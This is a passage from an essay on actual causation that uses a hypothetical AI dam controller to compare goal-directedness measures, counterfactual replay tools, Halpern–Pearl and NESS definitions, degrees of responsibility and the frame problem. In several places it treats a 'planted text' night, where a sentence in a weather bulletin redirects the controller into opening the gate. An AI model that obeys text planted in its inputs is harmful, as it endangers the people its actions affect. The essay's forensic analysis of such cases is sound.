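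The method needs only a record of behaviour, which is often all that is left after a flood. Kenton and colleagues object that it can therefore misclassify the well-fitting rock as an agent. They add that it works poorly where few behaviours are possible, such as a single choice between open and shut. A season's log of releases in varied weather would provide more evidence. Even then, one unusual release would barely change the odds, because both kinds of description allow for occasional mistakes. The log might show that the controller is usually best described as an agent without showing that a bit flipped on the second night.

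### Degrees of goal-directedness

More recent work measures how goal-directed a system is. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define it as the extent to which a model uses the abilities it has:

goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (best score its abilities allow − random score)

Suppose random commands would keep the town dry in 40 storms out of 100, the best use of the controller's forecasts would keep it dry in 90, and the controller keeps it dry in 80. The controller improves on random commands by 40 storms out of a possible 50, so its goal-directedness is 40/50, or 0.8. A controller with poor forecasts could score 1 by making the best use of them, and the town could still flood often.

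To estimate the best score, the researchers tested each ability separately and combined the results. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure the blocks any number of times, with a typical error of 10 per cent. Most of the eight models tested in spring 2025 were not fully goal-directed, often because they took too few measurements. The two best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, seemed to fall slightly short on two of the four tasks, but the gap was too small for the researchers to be certain. These models are now old, and the more lasting result is that goal-directedness was measurably different from task performance.

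Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, also looked inside the model. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, walk to a goal square on a grid. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key on every run. When they removed the door, the model still picked up the now useless key on 17 per cent of runs. About 97 per cent of its moves were optimal, but 75 per cent of the others went towards the key. An object in the input can apparently pull a model off course without containing any instruction, so text that isn't an attack can have some of the same effect.

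Arghal and colleagues could also decode a rough map of the grid, including the positions of the model and the goal, from the model's internal activations. The model's moves broadly agreed with this map. If the dam controller's internal picture of the river could be decoded in a similar way, a command that contradicted it would be a reason to suspect a fault, though a weak one, since the decoded maps are coarse.

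*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria and benchmarks, describes a test of "functional intentionality" that Chiappetta and Mahari derived from American case law and philosophical texts. On the test's scale for purpose, a system that only reacts scores 0, one that can restate its goals but is easily redirected scores 1, and one that keeps its goals within a single context scores 2. The controller presumably scores no higher than 1 if any sentence in a weather bulletin can redirect it.

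*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and the case of the triangle that changed its goal gives this conclusion some support. But an investigator of the four nights needs to know whether a particular command came from the controller's policy, and she doesn't need to measure how goal-directed the controller is for that.

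### What the program would have decided

*'Put the Car on the Stand'* (Judson, Elacqua and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool for investigating such questions about self-driving cars. In its example, a self-driving car detects another car signalling a right turn, enters the junction without right of way, and hits the other car when it goes straight on instead of turning. A car that drives reasonably might have done this, but so might one that drives recklessly or looks for chances to crash.

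They argue that what a car "would have decided to try to do" matters more here than what it might have done. What happens on a road also depends on other drivers and the surroundings, so a harmless result may be luck and a crash may be somebody else's fault. Their tool takes the car's program and logs, lets the investigator change the inputs at a chosen moment, and works out which decisions the program could then have made. It holds the outside world fixed from that moment, so the investigator doesn't need a model of the road. The first query can establish that the car chose to move, rather than moving because of, say, a brake failure.

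The researchers trained three versions of the car with different rewards, and all three made the same move in the actual crash. When the researchers varied only the other car's signal, the tool found a case in which the standard car would have stayed where it was, but none for the impatient or the pathological car. When they also varied the other car's position, the tool found such a case for the pathological car, but still none for the impatient car.

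An investigator at the dam could do something similar by feeding the logged inputs to a sound copy of the control program.

| Night | Command in the log | Command on replay | Replay with one input changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release to relieve the wall | Open | Open | Shut, if the strain is lower |
| Bit flipped in the command | Open | Shut | Not needed |
| Stuck valve | Shut | Shut | Not needed |
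| Planted text | Open | Open | Shut, if the sentence is missing |

The replay identifies the two hardware faults without any calculation about the river. It is less good at separating the first night from the fourth, because a genuine warning from an engineer would also change the command. To tell them apart, the investigator has to know who put the sentence there and whether the program's response depended on its prediction of what the gate would do.

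Judson and colleagues assume that the program is deterministic and that the logs match what really happened, so their method would not detect a bit that flipped in a reading before the program logged it. Running time is another limit. Even for a small program in a simulated town, queries about the signal took about eight seconds, and those about a range of positions took between two and five minutes.

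### Where the controller ends

All these tests assume that somebody has already decided what the system is. Kenton and colleagues concede that their labels depend on which variables the model includes. If the modeller leaves out the controller's command but keeps the gate's position, their procedure will label the gate a decision. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that Kenton and colleagues never define what makes a variable a mechanism. One can draw essentially the same causal model with or without mechanism variables, but the procedure finds an agent only when they are included.

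The procedure can also wrongly merge agents. Kenton and colleagues themselves report that it attributes all decisions to one agent when a human and a robot share a single utility. It could likewise merge a human operator and a controller that both work to keep the town dry, which would be unhelpful to anyone trying to establish which of them had opened the gate.

The memory chip's fault is not an action, wherever the investigator draws the system's boundary. If the system is the program, the fault came from outside it. If the system is the whole cabinet of electronics, the fault came from inside it, but the climber's grip also loosened because of something inside him, and that was not an action either. The boundary does matter for the frozen controller, because the test gives one answer if the system includes the training process and another if it doesn't. As with the description of the flood,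 the investigator should settle the boundary before seeing whom it favours.

### Does an agent have to understand?

Some philosophers would deny that any of the four releases was the controller's action. Davidson holds that an action must be intentional under some description. If he is right and a program has no intentions, the first night's release was the action of the people who built or ran the controller, or of nobody. Judson and colleagues lean towards this view of current systems, which they call "fancy toasters" that stand in for the agency of whoever controls them.

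Other philosophers accept a more minimal kind of agency. Frankfurt counts a walking spider as acting, whatever it understands. Dennett considers the thermostat the simplest artefact we can usefully treat as having beliefs and desires. On such views, the first night differs from the third roughly as a spider that walks differs from one whose legs somebody moves with strings. But Frankfurt also required the guiding mechanism to be the agent's own, and a critic can reply that a controller's mechanisms belong to the dam's owner.

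Judson and colleagues avoid the dispute by treating intention functionally. Courts cannot observe a person's thoughts, so they find that someone acted on purpose if the facts show conduct consistent with a purpose. An investigator can judge a program in the same way. Judson and colleagues admit that words like "intent" may lead people to credit machines with common sense or morality that they lack.

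The minimal sense of "action" is enough for working out what would have happened otherwise. A philosopher who thinks action requires understanding can say "a command that its policy produced" instead of "the controller's action", but would still remove the same command to work out how high the river would have risen without it.

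## What does the but-for test say, and how do causal models repair it?

To apply the but-for test, an investigator has to decide what would have happened without the command. The program might have sent "shut", it might have lost power, or an operator might have opened the gate by hand. The town floods in some of these cases and not in others, so the test needs a rule for choosing among them. David Lewis gave one in his 1973 paper "Causation", and most later work on the test starts from it.

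### The closest world without the release

Lewis described the alternatives as possible worlds, or complete ways things could have gone. On his account, "if the gate had stayed shut, the town would have stayed dry" is true if some world with a shut gate and a dry town is more similar to the actual world than any world with a shut gate and a flooded town. A world where the system sends "shut" and the storm is the same is very similar to ours. A world where it sends "shut" and the dam wall then collapses is much less similar, so the flood in that world doesn't count against the claim.

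In the basic dam case, the storm adds 1.5 m and the release adds 1.0 m. The town stays dry in the closest world without the release and in the closest world without the storm, so the flood depends on both.

Lewis also had to rule out reasoning backwards from a change to whatever would have led up to it. Suppose the system sounds a siren whenever the strain on the dam wall is high, and opens the gate a minute later for the same reason. If we could reason backwards, we would infer that without the siren the strain would have been low, so the gate would have stayed shut and the town would have stayed dry. The siren would then count as a cause of the flood. On Lewis's account, the strain is just as high in the closest world without the siren, but a tiny departure from the laws of nature stops the siren's current from flowing. The gate still opens and the town floods. Lewis accepted these small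 "miracles" in order to keep the past as it was.

The second half of Lewis's theory defines causation as a chain of dependence, which lets it handle cases with a backup. Suppose the dam has a backup controller that opens the gate if no signal from the main system arrives within a second. The main system sends its command, the backup switches off, and the gate opens. The flood doesn't depend on the command, because without it the backup would have opened the gate, yet the main system plainly caused the flood. Once the backup has switched off, however, the flood depends on the current in the main cable, and that current depends on the command, so Lewis's definition counts the command as a cause.

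Chains of dependence also make some odd events count as causes. Suppose a storm cracks a floodwall, a crew repairs and strengthens it, and the stronger wall keeps out the next flood. The town stayed dry because of the repair, and the repair happened because of the storm, so by Lewis's definition the storm helped keep the town dry, which few people would say.

### Where the test fails

Now suppose the storm and the release each add 2.5 m at the same time, so that the river reaches 8.0 m and the town is under three metres of water. Without either one, the river would still have reached 5.5 m and flooded the town. Neither passes the but-for test, so the test implies that neither caused the flood. This problem is called overdetermination. One response is to define the outcome more finely, as the depth of the flood, since the release did make it 2.5 m deeper. But that doesn't help if the dispute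 is about damage that the first few centimetres would have done. Lewis set such cases aside because he thought people had no firm opinions about them. Courts can't do that, and they have their own rules for harms with a second, natural cause.

In cases of preemption, people have firm opinions about the cause, and the but-for test contradicts them. The gate opens in the morning, adds 2.5 m, and floods the town at noon. A storm crest of 2.5 m arrives at six in the evening, when the streets are already under water. If the outcome is "the town flooded that day", it would have occurred without the release, because the crest would have flooded the town at six. The release therefore fails the test, although it obviously flooded the town.

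Lewis's chains don't help here. If the released water had vanished at eleven o'clock, halfway down the valley, the town would still have flooded at six. The backup controller switched off before the gate opened, so the flood still depended on a later link, but the storm remains able to cause the flood until the town is under water. Adding "at noon" to the description of the outcome would make the test work, but then anything that changes the timing of a flood would count as a cause of it, as the dinner did in Lewis's poisoning example.

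The but-for test also counts too many things as causes. Suppose the rain fell on a tributary that joins the river below the dam. If nobody had built the dam, there would have been no stored water to release, and the river would have peaked at 4.5 m. By this test, building the dam caused the flood, and so did founding a town on low ground. Lewis accepted all of these as causes. He thought people single out some causes and call the rest background, but he didn't discuss the principles they use to choose.

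### Turning the dam into equations

A structural causal model replaces the comparison of whole worlds with a calculation. It has exogenous variables, whose values come from outside the model, and endogenous variables, each with an equation that gives its value from the others. For the dam, one equation could be:

river level = 3.0 + rise from the storm + rise from the release

The equation works in only one direction. A storm raises the river, but pumping water into the river doesn't produce a storm. To work out a counterfactual, we intervene on a variable by replacing its equation with a value we choose, then solve the model again with the other equations unchanged. This also shows that the siren doesn't cause the gate to open. In a model where high strain sets off both, switching the siren off leaves the strain as it was, so the gate still opens.

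Halpern and Pearl first defined actual cause in these terms in 2001 and revised the definition in 2005. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, simplified it. On this version, an event, or a set of events, is an actual cause of an outcome in a given model if it meets three conditions:

- **AC1:** The event and the outcome both occurred.
- **AC2:** There is a set of other variables such that, if we keep them at the values they actually had and change the event, the outcome does not occur.
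- **AC3:** No smaller part of the event meets AC1 and AC2.

AC3 excludes irrelevant details from a cause. Without it, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, "dropping the cigarette and sneezing" would also count as a cause. In AC2, Halpern and Pearl added the option of holding a set of things as they actually were. If that set is empty, AC2 is the but-for test, so every but-for cause is still a cause.

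In the standard example, two children, Suzy and Billy, both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and breaks it, and Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Halpern points out that people who argue that Suzy broke the bottle appeal to the fact that her rock hit it and Billy's didn't. So we should keep the fact that Billy's rock didn't hit the bottle and take away Suzy's throw. The bottle then stays whole.

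For the dam, S is 1 if the storm comes and 0 if it doesn't, R is 1 if the system releases water, and F is 1 if the town floods. In all three cases S, R and F are actually 1. The preemption case also needs N, which is 1 if the released water floods the town at noon, and Q, which is 1 if the storm floods the town first.

| Case | Equations | Flood without the release? | Flood without the storm? | Actual cause |
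|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | F = min(S, R) | No | No | The release, and separately the storm |
| Overdetermination | F = max(S, R) | Yes | Yes | The release and the storm as a pair |
| Preemption | N = R; Q = min(S, 1 − N); F = max(N, Q) | Yes, but no if Q stays at 0 | Yes | The release |

In the overdetermined flood, setting R to 0 gives F = max(1, 0) = 1. The only other variable we could hold fixed is the storm, which floods the town by itself. Setting both R and the storm to 0 gives F = 0, so the pair meets AC2. Since neither meets AC2 alone, the pair also meets AC3. Halpern calls each member of such a pair "part of a cause".

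In the preemption case, N is actually 1 and Q is actually 0, because the town was already under water when the crest arrived. Setting R to 0 makes N equal to 0. If we let Q follow its equation, it becomes 1 and the town floods at six, which is why the but-for test gives the wrong answer. If we keep Q at its actual value of 0, then F = max(0, 0) = 0, so the release is a cause. The storm is not a cause, because if we set S to 0, the released water still floods the town at noon, and holding other variables at their actual values can't prevent that. The storm isn't part of a cause either, because any pair containing the release and the storm fails AC3.

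The calculation for the release uses a strange situation in which the gate stays shut and the crest arrives but somehow doesn't flood the town. This isolates the route by which the water actually reached the streets, so we can check whether the release mattered on that route. It isn't a forecast of what would have happened that day.

The 2001 and 2005 versions also let us set the other variables to values they never had. This made each member of an overdetermining pair a full cause, since the flood would have depended on the release if there had been no storm. But it also made some absurd things count as causes. Suppose A loads B's gun, B doesn't shoot, and C shoots the prisoner with his own gun. Under the 2001 version, A's loading the gun caused the death, because the death would have depended on it if B had fired and C hadn't. The 2005 revision fixed this case but not others. If a candidate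 wins by 17 votes to 2, the two people who voted against him are not causes of his victory, but under the 2005 version they become causes if there is also a third candidate who gets no votes. The 2015 version avoids both results.

Under Halpern's definition, however, a release that would have flooded the town by itself is only part of a cause if an equally large storm coincides with it. Halpern replies that what people ordinarily call causes often correspond to parts of causes in his sense. He doesn't claim to have found the right definition, and says the best one can do is show that a definition is useful.

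### A necessary part of a sufficient set

In the 1980s, the legal scholar Richard Wright addressed the same cases with what lawyers call the NESS test. Under this test, a condition is a cause if it is a necessary element of some set of actual conditions that together were sufficient for the outcome. In the overdetermined flood, the river's ordinary level and the release were together sufficient for the flood, and the release was necessary to that set because the river doesn't flood at its ordinary level. So the release was a cause. By the same argument, with the storm in place of the release, the storm was also a cause.

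On Wright's account, the storm fails the test in the preemption case, even though an ordinary river plus a 2.5 m crest is enough to flood a town. He requires the set to include everything the process needs to run to completion. For the storm to flood the town at six, the town had to be dry at six, and it wasn't. The causal model represents this same fact as Q = 0.

Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, turned a version of Wright's test into a formal definition. He gave conditions under which it agrees with the Halpern–Pearl definition of the time, and every example Halpern and Pearl had discussed meets those conditions. The 2015 definition counts only the pair as a cause where Wright's test counts each member.

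Unequal contributions are harder to handle. In Halpern's example, company A dumps 100 kg of pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60 kg, and the fish die. If it takes 120 kg to kill them, both companies are causes, and if it takes 50 kg, the pair is the cause. If it takes 80 kg, only A is a cause under the 2015 definition, because A's waste was enough to kill the fish by itself and B's was not. Halpern notes that the law would typically count B as a contributing cause. Under the older versions, whether B is a cause depends on how much A *could* have dumped, which seems peculiar. B is a cause if A had the option of dumping between 21 and 79 kg.

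Wright's test can count B as a cause if we may include only part of A's waste, since B's 60 kg is a necessary part of a sufficient set made up of that 60 kg and 20 kg of A's. The same puzzle arises with the dam. If the release adds 2.5 m of water and the storm adds 1.0 m, the release is the only cause of the flood under the 2015 definition, even though the storm contributed too.

### Degrees that are not shares

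Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, measure how responsible a cause is for an outcome, rather than only whether it is a cause. If somebody wins an election 11–0, each person who voted for him seems less responsible for the victory than if he had won 6–5. A cause's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that cause. In the 6–5 election, any of the winner's voters could have changed the result by switching sides, so k is 0 and each scores 1. In the 11–0 election, five others have to switch sides before one more vote matters, so each scores 1/6. Anything that isn't a cause scores 0. Bertossi (2023), in *Attribution-Scores and Causal Counterfactuals as Explanations in Artificial Intelligence*, uses the same formula to score how much individual records in a database explain the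 answer to a query.

In the basic dam case, the flood depends on both the release and the storm as things stand, so each scores 1. In the overdetermined case, the flood would depend on the release only if we removed the storm, and vice versa, so each scores 1/2.

The scores are not shares, so a score of 1/2 does not mean half the flood. They add up to 2 in the basic case and 6 in the 6–5 election, and they add up to 1 in the overdetermined case only by coincidence. The score also doesn't follow the amount of water. The system's release grows from 1.0 m in the basic case to 2.5 m in the overdetermined one, but its score falls by half because the storm has grown too. A lawyer would need a different number to divide the bill for the damage.

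The number measures how close an event came to making the whole difference. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes it as a "degree of necessity" and reports evidence that people think in a similar way. Gerstenberg and Lagnado had participants judge how responsible individual players were for a team's result in a game of counting triangles. Chockler and Halpern's model predicted the judgements better than either a simple counterfactual model or a model that scored each player by how far off their count was. This supports the formula as a description of how people assign responsibility within groups, but it doesn't show that the formula is the right way to divide responsibility between a controller and a storm.

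Chockler and Halpern distinguish blame from responsibility by taking into account what the agent believed. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) describes several marksmen who fire when only one has a live bullet. That marksman's degree of responsibility is 1 and the others' is 0, whatever any of them believed. Each marksman's degree of blame is the probability he assigned to having the live bullet.

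### Who chooses the variables?

The model gave the right verdict in the preemption case only because it had a variable for the storm flooding the town first. With only S, R and F, it would have had the same equation as in the overdetermined case, F = max(S, R), and therefore the same verdict. Critics object that if the verdict depends on which variables the modeller includes, then the modeller, not the world, determines what caused what.

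This objection draws on Halpern's own example of a forest that burns down after lightning strikes it and an arsonist drops a match. We can apply it to the overdetermined flood, where the two lots of water arrive together, by adding one variable, Q, which is 1 if the storm floods the town without any release. The equations become Q = min(S, 1 − R) and F = max(R, Q), and they make the same predictions as before about when the town floods. But now if we hold Q at its actual value of 0 and take away the release, the town stays dry. So the release is a full cause and the storm is no longer even part of one. If we instead add a variable for the release flooding the town without any storm, the storm becomes the cause and the AI system's release does not count as one. If we add variables for the storm alone, the release alone and the two together, both are full causes.

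An expert hired by one side could exploit this. Halpern regards it as an advantage, because the variables in a model show what the modeller cares about, and a modeller who distinguishes between ways of flooding presumably has a reason to.

That reply needs something more, because the lopsided model of the overdetermined flood is formally the same as the correct model of the preempted storm. The timing of the water makes the model correct in one case and biased in the other. In the preemption case, the storm could flood the town only if the release hadn't already done so, while the release would have flooded it at noon whatever happened at six. A gauge with a clock would show this. In the overdetermined case, neither the storm nor the release flooded the town alone, and a model that includes one of these facts should include the other. So the choice of variables isn't arbitrary, though the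 definition itself doesn't require it to be fair.

### Background conditions and normality

The definition counts every but-for cause as a cause, so it does not exclude the building of the dam. There is also a more general reason to think that equations are not enough. Suppose an assassin decides at the last minute not to poison a man's coffee, and a bodyguard who doesn't know this puts an antidote in it. The man survives. Either the antidote or the absence of poison would have been enough for that, so the case has the same structure as a flood that either the storm or the release would have produced. Yet most people would call the release a cause of the flood and deny that the antidote was a cause of the man's survival.

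Halpern's answer, developed further with Christopher Hitchcock, is to add a ranking of situations by how normal they are. When we test a cause, we may use a counterfactual situation only if it is at least as normal as what actually happened. The antidote matters only if we imagine a poisoning, which is not as normal as an ordinary cup of coffee. Building the dam matters only if we imagine the valley without it, which most people would find less normal than a dam whose gate opens at a bad moment. A night without the storm, or with the gate shut, is normal, so the storm and the release remain causes.

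"Normal" can mean what usually happens or what ought to happen, and people's judgements seem to mix the two. Suppose the controller has opened the gate in every storm for ten years. If "normal" means "usual", then leaving the gate shut in a storm is abnormal, so we may not use that situation as a comparison, and the release no longer counts as a cause. A controller that flooded the town often enough would therefore stop counting as a cause of the floods. To avoid this, an investigator has to rank situations by how the controller ought to behave, which makes the finding about causes depend partly on a judgement about duty.

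The ranking may also exclude too much. Halpern considers an engineer who flips a switch so that a train takes the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks rejoin, so the train arrives either way. With separate variables for "went left" and "went right", the definition makes flipping the switch a cause of the arrival, because if the switch is set back to the left while we hold fixed that the train didn't go left, the train doesn't arrive. Halpern rejects this result because it is abnormal for a train not to go left when the switch is set to the left. But it is surely also abnormal for a flood crest to reach a dry, low-lying town and leave it dry, and the verdict on the preempted storm relied on that scenario. A crest can fall short more easily than a train can leave its track, but that is a weak reason to treat the two cases differently.

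Writing down a ranking by hand is impractical for a system with thousands of possible states. In *Automated Discovery of Functional Actual Causes in Complex Environments*, Chuck, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) try to derive one from the structure of the problem, and they illustrate the difficulty with a chatbot that repeats whatever number from 1 to 1,000 the user types. An engineer has a similar range of actions, but only action 500 has any effect. It crashes the bot, which then outputs 0. Suppose the user types 500, the engineer takes action 200, and the bot outputs 500, which is offensive. Had the engineer taken action 500, the bot would not have produced that output, so under the 2015 definition the engineer's harmless action 200 is a cause of it.

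Chuck and colleagues take this to suggest that the engineer is "solely responsible". That is an overstatement, since the user's typing passes the same test. But the test still shouldn't count the engineer as a cause, and it would also count everyone else who could have pulled a plug.

Their remedy is to divide all possible situations into regions according to which variables the outcome depends on. In one region, the engineer does anything except action 500, and the output depends only on the user. An event counts as a cause only if the outcome depends on it in the region containing the actual situation, so the engineer's action is not a cause. The regions can be drawn in many ways, and the definition uses the one that explains the outcome with the fewest variables across the most situations.

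Chuck and colleagues also trained a neural network to find the regions from observations, and checked it in simulators that record which objects interact. It misidentified causes 13 per cent of the time in a task where a robot pushes a block past obstacles, and 3.6 per cent of the time in a simple brick-breaking game. The best rival method had error rates of 22 and 10 per cent on the same two tasks. Another method, closer to the plain but-for test, changed one object at a time and measured how much the predicted outcome moved. It was wrong 41 and 35 per cent of the time.

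The approach treats rare alternatives as unimportant, but sometimes they are the ones that matter. If the engineer's job was to switch the bot off when a user typed something offensive, she should have done so, even though it was only one of a thousand possible actions. By the same reasoning, a dam controller with a thousand settings could be excused for failing to save a town if only one setting would have saved it. The sizes of the regions also depend on how many idle actions someone lists and on the assumption that all situations are equally likely. Chuck and colleagues leave weighting the situations by probability to future work.

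### How long it takes to find every cause

With three or five variables, you can check the conditions by hand. In larger models, AC2 is hard to check because there are so many sets of variables you might hold fixed. Halpern proves that deciding whether a single event is a cause under the 2015 definition is NP-complete. Roughly, this means you can check a given set quickly, but nobody knows a method of finding the right one that stays fast as models grow. The problem is even harder under earlier versions of the definition.

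*Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (Woydt, Kersting and colleagues, 2026) presents the first procedure with a proof that it finds every actual cause of an outcome and nothing else. The procedure starts from the outcome that didn't happen, which in the dam example is a dry town, and works backwards through the equations to find every combination of values that would have produced it. Then, for each set of variables upstream of the flood, it checks whether changing some of them, while keeping the rest of the set at their actual values, could give one of those combinations. For Suzy and Billy, it returns two causes, Suzy's throw and her rock hitting the bottle. The corresponding causes in the preempted storm are the release and the flooding at noon.

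A complete list matters for the degree of responsibility, since an investigator who has missed a cause may also miss the shortest way of making the outcome depend on it. Woydt and colleagues use a version of the formula from Halpern's later work, in which the score is 1 divided by the total number of variables in the cause and variables held fixed. This gives 1 and 1/2 in the basic and overdetermined dam cases, as before. But it gives the release 1/2 in the preemption case, because we have to hold Q fixed. If k counts only the variables we would have to change, then holding Q at the value it already had adds nothing to k, and the release scores 1. That seems better, since the storm wasn't a cause.

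Producing the list may take nearly 4.8 million checks when 14 variables are upstream of the outcome, although in practice the procedure can skip most of them. Memory becomes a limit before the number of checks does. On a machine with 32 GB of memory, Woydt and colleagues' program completed all 390 of their test models, which had up to 15 variables, but failed when they tried 16. Each further yes-or-no variable doubles the number of combinations to store.

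A model of a dam can easily need more than fifteen variables. The procedure, like Halpern's definition, needs a model without feedback, but a dam's controller measures the river level and then changes it. The usual way to remove this loop is to give each hour its own variables, so that the level at nine affects the gate at nine, which affects the level at ten. Tracking rain, gate position and river level for six hours already takes 18 variables. The procedure also needs complete equations, and experts disagree about those for a real river.

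Programs that look for a single cause can be much faster. But in the basic dam case, such a program could report the release and stop, so the investigator would not learn that the storm was also a cause.

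## What stays the same when the AI system's action is taken away?

When an investigator removes the command "open" from the dam example, she has to decide what else changes. The released water is removed too, but the storm, the height of the dam wall and the colour of the gatehouse door stay the same. The laws of nature also still hold, so rain that had already fallen still runs downhill. These decisions seem obvious, but somebody has to write them down before a program can make them. A structural causal model contains them in its equations. If the equation for the river includes only the storm and the release, the modeller has assumed that nothing else in the model raises the river.

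The computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes ran into this difficulty in 1969 and named it the frame problem. They were using the situation calculus, a logical language for describing how actions change the world, to try to prove that someone could get into conversation with a friend by looking up his number and dialling it. The proof failed because nothing in their axioms guaranteed that the caller still had a telephone after opening the phone book, or that the friend was still at home. *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem* retells the example and quotes Hayes's later complaint that there ought to be an economical way to state what an action changes without listing everything it doesn't. McCarthy's draft *The Frame Problem Today* (1987) defines the problem as "avoiding having to state all the fluents that don't change", where a fluent is any property that can vary over time.

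A frame axiom is a statement that an action leaves a property unchanged. Brachman and Levesque's *KR & R* (2005) gives the example that dropping an object does not change its colour. McCarthy and Hayes expected to need one frame axiom for every pair of action and property. Soutchanski's *Introduction to Situation Calculus* (2025) puts the worst case at about 2 × A × F for A actions and F properties, because each pair needs one axiom for when the property is true and another for when it is false. A small model of the dam with 20 actions and 10 properties could therefore need 400 axioms, nearly all of them trivial. If the modeller forgot the axiom that a siren test leaves a shut gate shut, a program could not conclude that the gate was still shut after the test.

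Assuming that as little changes as possible doesn't always rule out implausible outcomes, as Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott, then at Yale, showed in 1986. In their example, now known as the Yale shooting problem, somebody loads a gun, waits, and then fires it at a turkey called Fred. We expect Fred to die. But in another story, the gun somehow unloads itself during the wait, and Fred survives. After the loading, each story contains exactly one change, either Fred's death or the unloading, so the assumption gives us no basis for choosing the sensible one.

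At the dam, a technician might unlock the gate in the evening and the system might send "open" the next morning. A rule that only minimises change allows a story in which the lock closed itself overnight and the command did nothing. Measuring the closeness of Lewis's possible worlds by counting changes would lead to the same problem. The story is wrong because nothing caused the lock to close, which a count of changes doesn't take into account.

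### One rule for one gate

Ray Reiter, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, found a way to generate the frame axioms from the effects. His method gives each property a single rule, called a successor-state axiom. Suppose that the gate opens when the system sends "open" or when the cable snaps, and shuts when the system sends "shut". Soutchanski's derivation, applied to the gate, goes like this:

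1. Collect everything that opens the gate into one condition: the latest event was *sendOpen* or *cableSnaps*. Do the same for everything that shuts it, which here is only *sendShut*.
2. Assume that these lists are complete. If the gate was shut before an event and open after it, the event must have been *sendOpen* or *cableSnaps*. If it went from open to shut, the event must have been *sendShut*. Soutchanski calls this the causal completeness assumption.
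3. Combine the two. Writing *do(a, s)* for the situation after event *a* happens in situation *s*:

Open(*do(a, s)*) ↔ *a* = sendOpen ∨ *a* = cableSnaps ∨ (Open(*s*) ∧ *a* ≠ sendShut)

Under this rule, the gate is open after an event if the event opened it, or if it was already open and the event didn't shut it. Sirens, storms and elections aren't listed as opening or shutting the gate, so they leave it as it was, and no separate statement about them is needed. Giving the lock its own axiom also excludes the self-closing lock, since the lock can then close only through an event listed as closing it.

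With one axiom for each property and one for each action's preconditions, the total number of axioms falls from 2 × A × F to F + A, or from 400 to 30 in the small model. This total excludes the axioms stating that differently named actions are different, and the number of those grows with the square of A.

We can now delete the command from a record and recalculate the gate's position.

| Event | Gate afterwards | Gate afterwards, with the command deleted |
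|---|---|---|
| 08:00, storm begins | Shut | Shut |
| 09:00, system sends "open" | Open | (deleted) |
| 10:00, siren sounds | Open | Shut |
| 11:00, cable snaps | Open | Open |

Because of the command, the gate was open for two hours when it would otherwise have been closed. It would have been open from eleven o'clock anyway, so any water that passed through after that would not count as an effect of the command under the but-for test.

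### Side effects and missing conditions

Soutchanski writes that Reiter's approach "sometimes" solves the frame problem. It works for simple actions that happen one after another, have fixed effects and don't involve time. The modeller must also have already worked out every indirect effect and listed it as if it were direct.

That requirement is hard to meet at a dam. Opening the gate raises the river, the river covers a road, and an ambulance has to turn back. If the axiom for the road mentions only roadworks, deleting the command to open the gate will leave the road under water even though the river never rose. The modeller could instead write general constraints and let the program derive the side effects, but a constraint doesn't specify what causes what. Suppose a lamp in the control room is lit exactly when the gate is open. If somebody unscrews the bulb, the constraint holds only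 if the gate shuts. To block this conclusion, the modeller has to add that the gate controls the lamp and not the reverse, as a causal equation would. Soutchanski notes that side effects are manageable when the dependencies aren't circular, but the dam's controller and the river depend on each other.

Preconditions cause a similar problem. McCarthy and Hayes noticed that the caller in their example might fail because someone had torn the page out of the phone book or inked out the number, or because the telephone system was down, and that they could always think of another obstacle. This is called the qualification problem, and Reiter's method handles it by ignoring the "minor" qualifications and treating the listed preconditions as complete. An investigator makes the same simplification when she claims that a backup controller would have opened the gate. She assumes that the backup had power,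 that its valve wasn't stuck, and that nothing she hasn't thought of would have stopped it. Nobody tested those conditions, because the backup never had to act.

### What counts as relevant

*The Frame Problem in Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy* distinguishes the logical problem from a philosophical one, which is how a person or machine manages to consider what matters and ignore the rest.

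Daniel Dennett illustrated the frame problem in a 1984 essay with three robots. The first learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. It pulls out the wagon holding the battery, but the bomb is on the wagon too. Its designers build a second robot that deduces the consequences of what it is about to do. The bomb goes off just after this robot has proved that pulling out the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. The third robot can tell relevant consequences from irrelevant ones. It is still outside the room, working through thousands of irrelevant consequences in order to ignore them, when the bomb goes off.

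A short list of axioms wouldn't have saved the second robot, because it would still have needed a way to pick which facts to think about. Jerry Fodor argued that the problem goes deeper, since almost any belief can turn out to be relevant to any other. He also attacked the idea that most things stay the same when something happens. He defined a particle as a "fridgeon" whenever his fridge is switched on, so switching on the fridge changes every particle in the universe. We don't count this as a change worth tracking, but the logic doesn't rule it out, and one could write a successor-state axiom for being a fridgeon.

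An accident investigator has an easier task than Dennett's robots because she has no bomb about to go off and she knows which outcome she cares about, so she can work backwards from it. Programs for the situation calculus do this by regression, which turns a question about a later situation into one about an earlier situation. To find out whether the gate was open at half past ten, the program starts with the last event, the siren. Sirens don't appear in the axiom for the gate, so the question becomes whether the gate was open before the siren. The program continues like this until it reaches an event that determines whether the gate was open, or the start of the record, and it skips facts that don't affect the gate, such as the colour of the walls.

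Regression finds only what is relevant according to the axioms, so it will miss anything important that they leave out. Somebody still had to decide that the cable belonged in the model and the gatehouse door didn't. I think this is the part of Dennett's and Fodor's problem that remains in an investigation. It resembles the earlier problem of choosing variables for a structural causal model, except that here omissions are usually made in good faith.

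### Events that nature has to supply

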